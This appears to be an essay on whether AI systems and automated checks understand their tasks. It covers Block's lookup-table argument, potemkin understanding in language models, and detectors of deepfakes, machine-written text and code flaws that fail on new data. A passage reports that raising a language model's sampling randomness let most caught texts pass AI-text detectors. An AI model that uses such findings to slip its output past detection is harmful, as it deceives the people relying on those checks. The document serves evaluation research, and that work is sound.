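Block argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge, typing questions to it and to a person, can't tell which is which. He first revises the test, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. A remark about "my father" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply. Under the revised test, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" because intelligent people may be paralysed or may not want to answer.

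He then argues that even this improved definition fails:

1. The number of different conversations that people can type in an hour is finite, though enormous.
2. A large team could in principle list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine stores the list. When the questioner types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, it picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence.
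4. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, so it is intelligent by the definition.
5. But all it does is look up what its programmers wrote, and Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how the replies come about.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius until people learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. Block claims only that some processing is too simple to count as intelligent. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different mental mechanisms. He admits that he can't say much about what the richer kind of processing involves.

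Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, but the argument also applies to checks. A check that stored the right verdict for every possible message would fully satisfy the performance view, but it would understand nothing according to the process view.

One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it, even one that breaks the laws of physics. This answer works only against people who make that conceptual claim. Someone who claims only that anything with this capacity in the actual world will turn out to be intelligent can accept the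 whole thought experiment.

Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that a system must avoid an exponential explosion of search, where each extra step multiplies the work. Block replies that this gives up the performance view, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. The condition may also be hard to get right. Human brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful. A strict version would then rule out people, while a looser one might let in a cleverly compressed table.

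*Behaviorism and psychologism* raises a different objection to the argument. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. If that is right, the example doesn't show that processes matter. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, also gives process a smaller role, arguing that how someone came to a belief matters when we judge whether they know a fact, but what they achieve matters when we judge whether they understand it.

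The impossibility of building the table is more useful for judging real checks than it was for Block's argument. By his figures, a table of yes-or-no verdicts on single 20-word sentences would need 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes, which would fit on a few hard disks. A table for messages of two such sentences would need 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can hold. A check that does well on random long messages therefore can't be using a complete table like Block's, but it could still be using a surface cue that happens to work on those messages.

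### Potemkin understanding

Schools test understanding with short exams, and people trust the results. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) explains why such exams work for people and might not work for machines. The paper defines an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant string valid or invalid. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct, and understanding the concept means having f = f\*. This definition fits the performance view.

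Nobody can check every string, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if they have the correct interpretation, f\*. In symbols, if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone set, then f = f\*.

Suppose people make only two mistakes about haiku, which have lines of five, seven and five syllables. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others accept any three-line poem. Anyone who makes either mistake will accept a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables, so a person who rejects it must have the right interpretation. But a program that accepts only poems containing the word "frog" will also reject that poem if the word isn't in it, even though the program doesn't count syllables.

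When a model answers a whole keystone set correctly but its interpretation isn't f\*, Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages. Human exams are valid for language models if the models' possible interpretations are the same as people's. A short test is enough only because the candidates can differ in so few ways, as with the simple Lisp programs.

To see whether potemkins occur, the group asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. They then had to use those concepts in three ways:

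| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this a haiku? | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill the gap so that this becomes a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is how often a model answers wrongly about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, the group doubled the rate so that 1 means chance. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it said the two words don't rhyme. On the what-if view, GPT-4o would be like Hills's meat-eater, who can state the principle but not apply it.

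Results varied widely across subjects. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases.

The group also checked nine models for internal contradictions by having each one produce examples and non-examples of each concept and then classify them. On average, a model's classifications contradicted its original labels about 11% of the time, ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a further test, each model wrote new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, wrote answers to them, including some deliberately wrong ones, and graded those answers. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The group treats this as a lower bound on misunderstanding because it doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own bad answer.

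### Objections to the potemkin experiments

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the experiment doesn't show that models fail in a way people don't. The post also objects that the group offers no way to prove that a keystone set is sufficient.

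Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. They tried longer exams, requiring up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and found only modest gains on ten further questions. But they didn't give the tasks to people, relying instead on examples of mistakes that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make. The post's author doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly. The experiment shows a gap between how well models define a concept and how well they use it, but without a human comparison it doesn't show how much smaller that gap is in people.

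The post also accuses the group of inflating the rates by doubling them, and includes a table with every figure halved. Halving is correct for the classification figures but wrong for generation and editing, which the group had not doubled.

All the models in the experiment are now old, but newer models still contradict themselves. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average agreement between a model's output and its own later judgement was 0.89 for single valid examples of a concept but 0.60 for lists of examples.

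But consistency was a poor sign of correctness. More consistent models also reproduced more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed as errors, even after an adjustment for their scores on medical exam questions. This link appeared in comparisons between models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes. With only ten models, the link could have many causes. A check that approves everything it produces would also look perfectly consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig note that their measure doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

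### When a failure doesn't show a lack of understanding

Block points out that a system might fail the Turing test "for some extraneous reason" and still be intelligent. One such reason is a bad label. In the potemkin experiment, the models misclassified about 21% of the game theory examples, where a calculation can settle the answer, and 27% of the literary ones. The figure rose to 35% for psychological biases in Reddit posts, where the majority opinion of three psychologists counted as the right answer. Biases may be harder to recognise, but some of those errors could be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

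In other cases the label is defensible but the question is barely answerable, so a case that every model misses is worth rechecking. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 altered definitions that every model tested accepted as correct. One defined "conversational" as describing a system in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog". The researchers had cut the words "between the user and the system", but most readers would fill them in, and the paper concedes that people would also find such omissions hard to spot.

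A check may also miss a request because it never receives the evidence. If a customer sends a photo of a handwritten refund request, a check that reads only text gets an empty message. The shop should still include this request in its miss rate, but the miss doesn't show whether the check can recognise requests it can read.

Explanations like these are easy to invent afterwards, and someone who accepts all of them will never count a failure. It helps to address them before the test by having people who haven't seen the check's verdicts label the cases, and by confirming that the check can read the format. Arakelyan's group did something similar. They used only sentences that the models already classified correctly and rewordings that both people and the models accepted, so bad labels or unreadable text are unlikely to explain their 58%.

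### When a success doesn't show understanding

A program that looks only at the last digit sorts every whole number correctly into even and odd. On the performance view, it therefore understands evenness, unless the range of cases includes more than ordinary decimal numbers. The what-if view also considers what would happen in base 9. There "10" means nine, which is odd, so the last digit no longer shows whether a number is even. People who know that the rule works because ten is even can predict this, but the program can't. On the process view, comparing one digit with a list is probably too simple to count as understanding anything, though unlike Block's table it uses a real fact about numbers.

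The program will never sort decimal numbers incorrectly, so people who use it for that needn't care whether it understands the task. Understanding matters when a program isn't guaranteed to be correct and people want to know whether its past success will continue.

A language model can answer a hard question correctly without working it out correctly. Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri's team had language models multiply numbers and examined each intermediate step. Sometimes the final answer was right although the steps were completely wrong, which Dziri takes as a sign of memorisation. After the team trained GPT-3 further on multiplication, it was nearly perfect on problems it had seen but did poorly on new ones. Checking only the final answers to familiar problems would not have revealed either weakness.

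### What each view counts as evidence

| View | Evidence for understanding | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Few errors on random cases from many sources | Many errors on readable, correctly labelled cases from a new source |
| What-if | Verdicts that change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does | Correct verdicts or explanations that don't carry over to edited cases |
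| Process | Signs that the check uses whatever makes the case have the property | Signs that it uses stored answers or a surface cue, even if every verdict is right |

The same result can therefore mean different things. On the performance view, the tissue-slide classifier whose accuracy fell at a new hospital understood tumours less well than its scores at the old hospitals suggested. On the what-if view, the drop is weak evidence about understanding, because the new slides may have differed from the old ones in many ways at once. Researchers would need slides that differ in only one respect to learn which changes affected the verdict. On the process view, the drop is a reason to suspect that the classifier relied on a surface cue, which researchers could look for by examining which features of the slides it uses.

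## Detectors tried on data they were not built on

Li and colleagues tested their tissue-slide classifier on slides from a new hospital. Many groups have tested other detectors in the same way. They take a detector that does well on its own benchmark and, without changing it, score it on a collection that other people assembled or that newer tools produced. The difference between the two scores measures the drop directly, whereas the shift bound only limits how large it can be.

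The drop in performance alone doesn't show its cause, but some studies narrow it down, for example by matching each fake with a real counterpart or having people do the same task.

### Deepfakes

A *deepfake* is an image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. For years, most research concerned footage in which software had put one person's face on another's body, or changed the expression on a real face, and left the rest of the footage unchanged. FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of such videos, became a standard training set for detectors.

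Newer generators produce the whole scene. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real five-second clips of one person speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio, and used seven generators to make 2,420 fake counterparts. They tried to leave detectors few clues other than traces of the generation itself. An AI model described each real clip, and every generator worked from that description. All the clips have the same length and resolution, and none has sound or large captions.

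The group then tested nine published detectors, all trained on FaceForensics++, on DF26 and Celeb-DF++, a 2025 collection of swapped and animated faces. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors. The first two analyze how a video changes over time, and the others score single frames.

| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 0.943 | 0.498 |
| PwTF-DVD | 0.923 | 0.631 |
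| GenD-PE | 0.899 | 0.697 |
| DFD-HR | 0.816 | 0.635 |
| Effort | 0.787 | 0.440 |

None of these detectors had trained on Celeb-DF++, so the two video detectors had already passed a test on data from a new source. But Celeb-DF++ consists of manipulated faces, so their builders could learn little from that test about how the detectors would perform on the output of generators that create the whole picture.

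The averages also hide large differences between generators. PwTF-DVD scored 0.929 on clips that Wan 2.2 generated from text, 0.567 on those from HunyuanVideo 1.5 and 0.267 on those from Google's Veo 3.1. The last score is well below chance, which means PwTF-DVD usually rated a real clip as more likely to be fake than a Veo clip. Effort scored 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, so reversing its verdicts would have made it a fairly good detector for that generator. In both cases, the features that the detector had learned to treat as signs of forgery were more common in the real clips than in the fake ones.

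To find out how much the old training data contributed to the low scores, Shykula and colleagues trained a fresh copy of GenD-PE on DF26's podium videos, using fakes from only one generator, HunyuanVideo, and tested it on the other two settings. Its AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo, although its training data included no clips from either. The new fakes therefore do contain traces that a detector can find. However, the score on a third commercial generator, Kling, stayed at about 0.70. When the group trained on fakes from LTX 2.3 instead, the average over all generators fell from 0.760 to 0.723. Newer training data can help a great deal, but the study offers no way to predict which generator a developer should train on.

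DF26 is still a laboratory collection. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media since 2018, mostly about American politics. Outside sources, such as fact-checkers, had verified each one. Of 15 detectors from universities and a US government programme, the best reached an AUROC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Four of nine commercial tools scored above 0.94 on images, but the best of the three that accepted videos reached only 0.78.

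The accuracy results look different because most of the collection is fake. A program that labels everything fake is right on 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four of the nine commercial tools had a higher accuracy than that on images, and none did on videos. OpenAI's GPT-5, then a current model, had an AUROC of 0.97 on images but was right on only 85% of them. The free model LLaVA-v1.5-13B labeled everything fake, so its accuracy on videos was almost 13 points higher than GPT-5's. An accuracy of 80% on this collection is therefore little evidence that a detector can tell real from fake. The 86% and 82% figures also imply that only about 32 of the images and 32 of the videos were real, too few to measure false alarms well.

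An earlier collection of fakes from social media, Deepfake-Eval-2024, did much to establish that deepfake detectors fail outside the laboratory. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that open-source detectors' AUROC was 45–50% lower on it than on academic benchmarks. Its creators also further trained three open-source image detectors on part of the collection. These detectors were then 61% to 69% accurate on the rest, where calling everything fake would have scored 61%. The best commercial tool reached 82%.

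Part of that gap came from how the open-source detectors had been trained. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reworked the approach behind one of the three, raising its score from 63% to 81%. They describe this as better tuning, but they also tried newer image models and adjusted the whole network, whereas the original method trained only a simple classifier on top. Tuning did matter for one of their models, where lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) raised accuracy on a small validation set from 61% to 84%. A poor score on new data can thus come from careless training as well as from the data itself. But Castaneda and colleagues trained and tested on images from the same collection, so their 81% doesn't show how well the detector would handle fakes from later generators.

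Miyachi and Uys, who work for the detection company BitMind, argue that any fixed detector goes out of date and needs constant retraining. They tested successive versions of their product on media from generators that the oldest version had never seen. The AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on videos. Later versions may have trained on media from some of those generators, so the gains support retraining on fresh data but don't show that a detector can work well without it. At a threshold that flags 1% of real videos, their detector catches only 24% of the fake ones in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

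### Machine-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can fail on new data by missing text from a new language model or by wrongly flagging text from a new group of people. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, traces both errors to one cue, how predictable a text is to a language model.

Language models tend to choose likely words, which makes their text predictable, but careful formal prose by people is predictable too. Smirnov trained a detector based on ELECTRA, a small language model, and ran it on formal essays by native English-speaking students. It rated the median essay 99.5% likely to be AI-written, but gave only about 10.5% to text from a language model set to choose words more randomly. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 70% of the essays and a third of a set of professional news articles.

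Experiments with altered texts support this explanation. When Smirnov increased the randomness of a language model's word choice, 86 of 100 texts that the detector had caught passed as human. Correcting the grammar in essays by learners of English makes the essays more predictable, and it raised their AI scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar edits to already clean news articles barely changed their scores.

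Smirnov then compared only AI and human texts that were equally predictable according to the detector's internal measure. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on text from language models it had not trained on, but stayed at 0.99 on news articles like those in its training data. The detector had evidently also learned cues other than predictability, but they worked only on familiar sources.

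The detector's surface cue carried over to new data, where such cues usually fail, but it also caused false alarms. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar language models, the detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections. Smirnov tried six kinds of correction, and none removed the false alarms while preserving detection of unfamiliar models. *Amplifying, Not Learning* also proves that, if a human text's score depends only on its predictability, no change of threshold can equalise the false alarm rates of different groups of writers without making the detector useless. Training on correctly labelled formal human writing helped, but someone would have to collect such labels for every group of writers.

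In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) used formal writing from the start, taking proofs and paragraphs from scientific papers from 2019 to 2021, before ChatGPT came out. They removed one passage at a time and had one of 15 language models write a replacement after reading the rest of the paper. Their detector, also called SnapJudge, works from an image of the typeset passage. With a threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 human passages, it caught 92% of the proofs and 93% of the prose written by the five strongest models.

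To test the detector on unseen models, they trained a smaller version four times, each time leaving out one of GPT-5.1, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested it on the missing model. On average, detection fell from 88.0% to 81.2% for proofs and from 84.7% to 80.6% for prose. These losses are small compared with those on DF26, but they may understate how hard it is to detect a completely new model. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini both come from OpenAI, so when one was left out, the other stayed in training.

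A second detector read the LaTeX source, the code used to typeset a paper. On the missing models, it lost 11.0 points on proofs, compared with 6.8 for SnapJudge. Huang and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on markup habits, such as which of two symbols a model uses to open a formula. Both symbols look the same once typeset, so SnapJudge couldn't use this cue. The full-size LaTeX detector was slightly better than SnapJudge on familiar models, so a developer who tested only on those would have picked the version that probably works less well on unfamiliar models.

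SnapJudge also did well on other kinds of writing. On four public collections, including one of peer reviews, it caught at least 84% of the AI text and, at its usual threshold, falsely flagged no more than 0.02% of the human text. One likely reason is that every human passage in Huang and colleagues' training data was formal and was paired with an AI passage that filled the same gap in the same paper, so predictability alone would have been a poor way to tell them apart. The results show that a detector can work on text from new language models without flagging much formal prose. They are consistent with Smirnov, who also found that formal human examples help, but nobody has reported running SnapJudge on Smirnov's student essays.

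### Security flaws in code

Researchers who train detectors for security flaws usually collect examples from software projects' histories. When a developer fixes a flaw, the old version of the function becomes an example of flawed code. This takes little effort, but a single update may also change functions that had no flaw, which are then mislabeled as flawed. Projects also copy code from each other, so the same function can end up in both the training set and the test set.

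The PrimeVul benchmark dealt with these problems by checking labels more strictly, removing duplicates and splitting the data by date, so that detectors are trained on older code and tested on newer code. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, report that StarCoder2, a language model for code with seven billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.26% on an older benchmark, Big-Vul, and 3.09% on PrimeVul. *F1* combines *precision*, the share of flagged functions that are flawed, and *recall*, the share of flawed functions that are flagged, and it is low if either is low.

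A drop that large leaves little doubt that the older score was misleading. But PrimeVul made all its corrections together, so we can't tell from the drop which one mattered most. F1 also depends on the share of flawed functions, which can vary between benchmarks.

PrimeVul includes a stricter test that pairs each flawed function with its repaired version. The two often differ by only a line or two, so a detector that goes by the topic or style of the code will give both the same verdict. To get a pair right, it must flag the flawed version and clear the repaired one. Tossing a coin for each function would get a quarter of the pairs right. Flagging everything would find every flaw but get no pairs right.

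Wang and Huang list two earlier systems built on large language models that got 18.6% and 21.4% of the pairs right, both below the 25% expected from coin flips. A system can score below chance because it tends to give near-identical functions the same answer, while coin flips are independent. Their own system, Phoenix, reached 64.4%, but before judging a function it saw both versions of the code and the published description of the flaw, and wrote down the requirement that the repair satisfies. Its score therefore measures how well a model applies a known requirement, which is easier than finding a flaw nobody has described.

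Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested language models on 187 PrimeVul pairs, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version, showing them one function at a time. One DeepSeek model, without reasoning, flagged 45% of the flawed functions and 36% of all functions. Another, with reasoning, flagged 78% of the flawed functions and 69% of all functions. Since half the functions were flawed, these figures imply that the first model flagged about 27% of the repaired functions and the second about 60%. Both models therefore flagged flawed functions about 18 percentage points more often than repaired ones, so the second flagged more functions but was no better at telling the two versions apart.

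These models were given only the function itself. Wang and Huang cite an analysis in which more than 90% of real flaws depended on code elsewhere in the project, for instance on whether another function had already checked the input. Some pairs may therefore be impossible to judge from the function alone. Neither study tested agents that can open the rest of the project, compile it and run it, so the results don't show what such agents can find.

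### Whether written rules lose more than learned detectors

Developers had trained nearly all of these detectors on examples. A written rule could fail more often than they do on new data, because it contains only what its author thought of, or less often, because its author can base it on a fact that stays true when the data changes.

Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, compared rule-based and learned detectors of interference with satellite navigation, where someone drowns out the satellites' signals (jamming) or imitates them (spoofing). In a simulation, Baweja tuned 13 detectors on strong disturbances and tested them on weaker ones. Some were physics-based rules that use one measured quantity, such as how far the signal stands out from the noise. For three of these quantities, Baweja also trained a detector on that quantity alone. In each case, the rule and the learned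 detector lost exactly the same amount of AUROC on the weaker disturbances (0.025, 0.051 and 0.023 for the three quantities).

The match is exact because a learned detector of this type, given one number as input, can only rescale it. Rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Baweja acknowledges this and presents the comparison as an illustration, but it still makes clear that training can't protect a detector that receives no more information than the rule.

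Learned detectors that used all five quantities lost an average of 0.013, compared with 0.029 for the physics rules. Baweja attributes the smaller drop to the wider range of evidence, which is plausible because a disturbance too weak to show in one measurement may still show in another. But all the five-quantity detectors were trained, so this comparison can't separate the effect of more evidence from the effect of training.

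A rule based on physics can also rely on a surface cue. Baweja set up four detectors on the weakest fake signal in real recordings of GPS spoofing, where their AUROCs were between 0.57 and 0.67. The detectors treated poor signal quality as a sign of spoofing, which was somewhat accurate when the spoofer was weak. As the spoofer's power increased, the AUROCs fell below 0.5, because a strong fake signal appears to be of better quality than the faint genuine one from a satellite.

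Baweja also tried to predict how much performance each detector would lose from the spread of its scores in the original test. For detectors not used to fit the prediction, this explained 47% of the variation in the simulation but only 11% in one set of field recordings. For attack types not used in the fitting, the predictions on those recordings were worse than guessing the average. It is also theoretically impossible for any such method to work for every kind of shift.

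Network security offers a test of rules that are not based on physics. Many organisations monitor their traffic with Suricata, which raises an alert when traffic matches a written rule. One rule matches requests for the address of `antivirus-update.top`, a site that a known group of attackers used to control infected machines. The rule no longer detects this activity if the attackers switch to another domain name.

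In *RULEAUTOPILOT*, Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a system in which a language model writes Suricata rules from recordings of malware traffic. They ran the rules from each recording on all the other recordings to see whether the rules worked beyond the one they came from. They did the same with rules written by human experts. The table separates recordings of the same malware family (closely related programs) from recordings of other families.

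| Rules | Target | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Same family | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Generated | Same family | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Expert | Other families | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Generated | Other families | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The expert rules had perfect precision because Ur Rehman and colleagues counted traffic as malicious if the full set of expert rules flagged it, so an expert rule could never raise a false alarm. They also counted malicious traffic as harmless if no expert rule recognised it, so the true recall of both kinds of rule may be lower than measured.

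The low recall on other families isn't a defect in the individual rules, since a rule about one group's web address isn't meant to catch another group's malware. It becomes a problem when someone assumes that such rules will catch 60% of malware in general. In the coverage formula, the same-family figure is close to r, while a new family lowers c.

Neither study compares a large set of written rules with a trained detector on the same new data, so we can't tell from them which loses more performance. In both studies, the loss depended on what information the detector used. A single web address or a single signal measurement was a weak basis for a decision, whether a person chose the rule or it came from training.

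### Harder cases, disputed labels and wrong thresholds

A detector can also score worse on new data because the new cases are harder, whether or not it relies on a surface cue. This may account for part of the gap in OWE-Bench. Difficulty is the only thing that changes in Baweja's simulation, where a weaker disturbance leaves less evidence for any detector to find.

Shykula and colleagues tested how hard DF26 is for people by showing clips to an estimated 118 volunteers. The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% of those in Celeb-DF++. Their accuracy on real clips was about 76% for both collections. DF26's fakes are therefore harder for people to recognise, and the same difficulty may explain some of the detectors' losses.

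But people and detectors were fooled by different clips. The volunteers recognised 77% of the Grok Imagine clips as fake, while eight of the nine detectors scored below 0.5 on them. The volunteers flagged only 25% of the clips that LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video, about as often as they flagged real clips, while three detectors scored 0.80 to 0.84 on those clips. After retraining on another generator's fakes, GenD-PE scored 0.968 on Grok Imagine. The detectors had failed on the Grok clips because they had learned the wrong cues, not because the clips were inherently hard to detect.

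Conflicting labels can also lower a detector's score. Wang and Huang found a function in the programming language mruby that appears twice in PrimeVul's paired test set with identical code. One copy is labeled "good" because it contains the fix for one flaw, and the other is labeled "bad" because it still contains a second flaw that someone found later. No detector that sees only the code can get both right. Wang and Huang found ten cases of the same or similar code with opposite labels, too few to explain scores near chance on the whole set.

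People may disagree about what counts as AI-written text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 texts by people and had language models write new texts on the same material and reword both the human texts and their own. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the original human texts.

| Text | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 91.2% | 93.5% |
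| Written by AI, reworded by AI | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, reworded by AI | 30.8% | 15.1% |

The two detectors flag 15% to 31% of the texts in the last row. If they are meant to detect wording chosen by AI, they miss most of these texts. If they are meant to detect content supplied by AI, these texts are not AI-written and every flag is a false alarm. A university that forbids students to polish their essays with AI would therefore be concerned about the misses, and one that allows it would be concerned about the false alarms.

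Finally, a detector may still rank new cases well even though its threshold is wrong for them. In the study of political deepfakes, the commercial tool Hive Moderation had the highest AUROC (0.78) of the three that accepted videos, but its accuracy was only 44.5%. The published rates imply that it missed 93 of 141 fake videos and wrongly flagged 3 of 32 real ones. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes. In Smirnov's study, the threshold caused too many false alarms. At a setting meant to give 1% false alarms, the ELECTRA detector flagged 40% of the formal essays. At a stricter setting that still caught 90% of the AI text in its home domain, it flagged 5.5%.

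Huang and colleagues separated the effect of a poorly set threshold from a loss of information. They tested Pangram 4, a commercial text detector whose makers report that it catches more than 99% of AI text. It caught 36% of proofs by the strongest language models when given their LaTeX source. When the group moved the threshold to allow false alarms on 0.1% of human passages, it caught 87.5%, so most of the shortfall came from the threshold. On plain text extracted from the finished page, where formulas lose their layout, it caught 32% at its own threshold and 66% at the adjusted one. The adjustment helped less there, probably because extraction had removed some of the evidence. Both adjusted figures are rough, because the group set the threshold on 3,000 human passages, and 0.1% of those is only three passages.

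A threshold that is wrong for the new data still causes errors, even if it is easier to correct than a detector that relies on the wrong cue. Correcting it requires new cases with known true labels. Lin and colleagues point out that people who use a deepfake detector seldom have such cases.

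## Experiments that change one thing at a time

A new collection of videos or essays differs from the old one in many ways, so a lower score on it can have several causes. A metamorphic test, like those that exposed the flaw in the refund rule, edits a single case, so an error has far fewer possible causes. If the verdict changes when it should stay the same, the edit caused the error.

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. For a program f that labels the sentiment of a sentence, one relation to test is f("The movie is good") = f("The movie is excellent"). The tester doesn't need to know the right label for either sentence, because if the labels differ, at least one is wrong. Both may still be wrong if they match.

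Other relations require the output to change. Testers need both kinds, because a check that never flags anything passes every test where the output should stay the same, and a check whose output changes with every edit passes all the others.

### CheckList and contrast sets

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought such tests from software engineering into language processing with a method called CheckList. It combines edits that should not change the output, edits that should shift it in a known direction, and simple labelled sentences built from templates. They used it to test the sentiment tools that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The table gives the share of tests that each tool failed.

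| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one place name for another; the sentiment should stay the same | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Add a phrase such as "You are lame"; the text should not become more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| Label sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |

The group also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training both on the same sentiment benchmark. Their accuracy on its held-out cases was similar, at 92.7% and 94.8%, but on sentences like the one about the plane, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

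To build a contrast set, experts make small edits to cases from a benchmark's test set, usually changing the right answer. One case in Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, pairs two photographs with the statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The statement is true, but it becomes false if "two" becomes "three" or "dogs" becomes "cats". The experts wrote their edits without seeing any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. They did this for ten benchmarks and tested a strong model on each. All ten models did worse on the edited cases, by 4.6 to 25.7 points.

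One of these benchmarks edits the final phrase of a sentence so that it belongs with a different word. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs with "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs with "demanded". A parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, got both versions right for only 17.3% of such pairs. It mostly based its reading on the words before the final phrase, regardless of what the phrase contained. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark, where few sentences differ only in this way.

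Edited cases might also be harder for everyone. To check, members of the group answered questions that others had written for four of the benchmarks. On film reviews, people lost 0.4 points and the model lost 9.6, so difficulty explains very little of the model's drop. On a benchmark about what pronouns and other expressions refer to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so difficulty may explain a good part of the drop.

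### Compliance detectors without the right rule

Companies that use language models in banking, health care and other regulated work increasingly use automatic detectors to find breaches of written rules. Suppose a rule requires personal data to be deleted within 90 days, and a case describes a company that kept it for 400. A detector that flags the case may have compared 400 with 90, or it may only have responded to a story that sounds like a violation. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities by changing the rule and keeping the case the same.

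Their subjects included several guard models and an *activation probe* of their own. A probe reads the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a text. Write a(x) for the numbers at one layer of the model once it has reached the end of text x. The group averaged these numbers over sample texts that comply with their rules (ā⁺) and over texts that violate them (ā⁻), then scored each new text by its position along the line between the two averages:

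score(x) = a(x) · (ā⁺ − ā⁻) / ‖ā⁺ − ā⁻‖

A high score means the text resembles the compliant samples. The group built and tested the probe on a benchmark of cases from 20 fields, such as data protection and health privacy. Each case originally had a rule, a scenario and an outcome, such as a fine, but the group removed the outcome. They then rebuilt the probe on cases with the rule missing or wrong, and did the same with a *bag-of-words* classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order.

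| Text | AUROC of probe | AUROC of bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario with its own rule | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Scenario with another case's rule from the same field | 0.955 | |
| Scenario with a rule from a different field | 0.955 | |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 | 0.588 |

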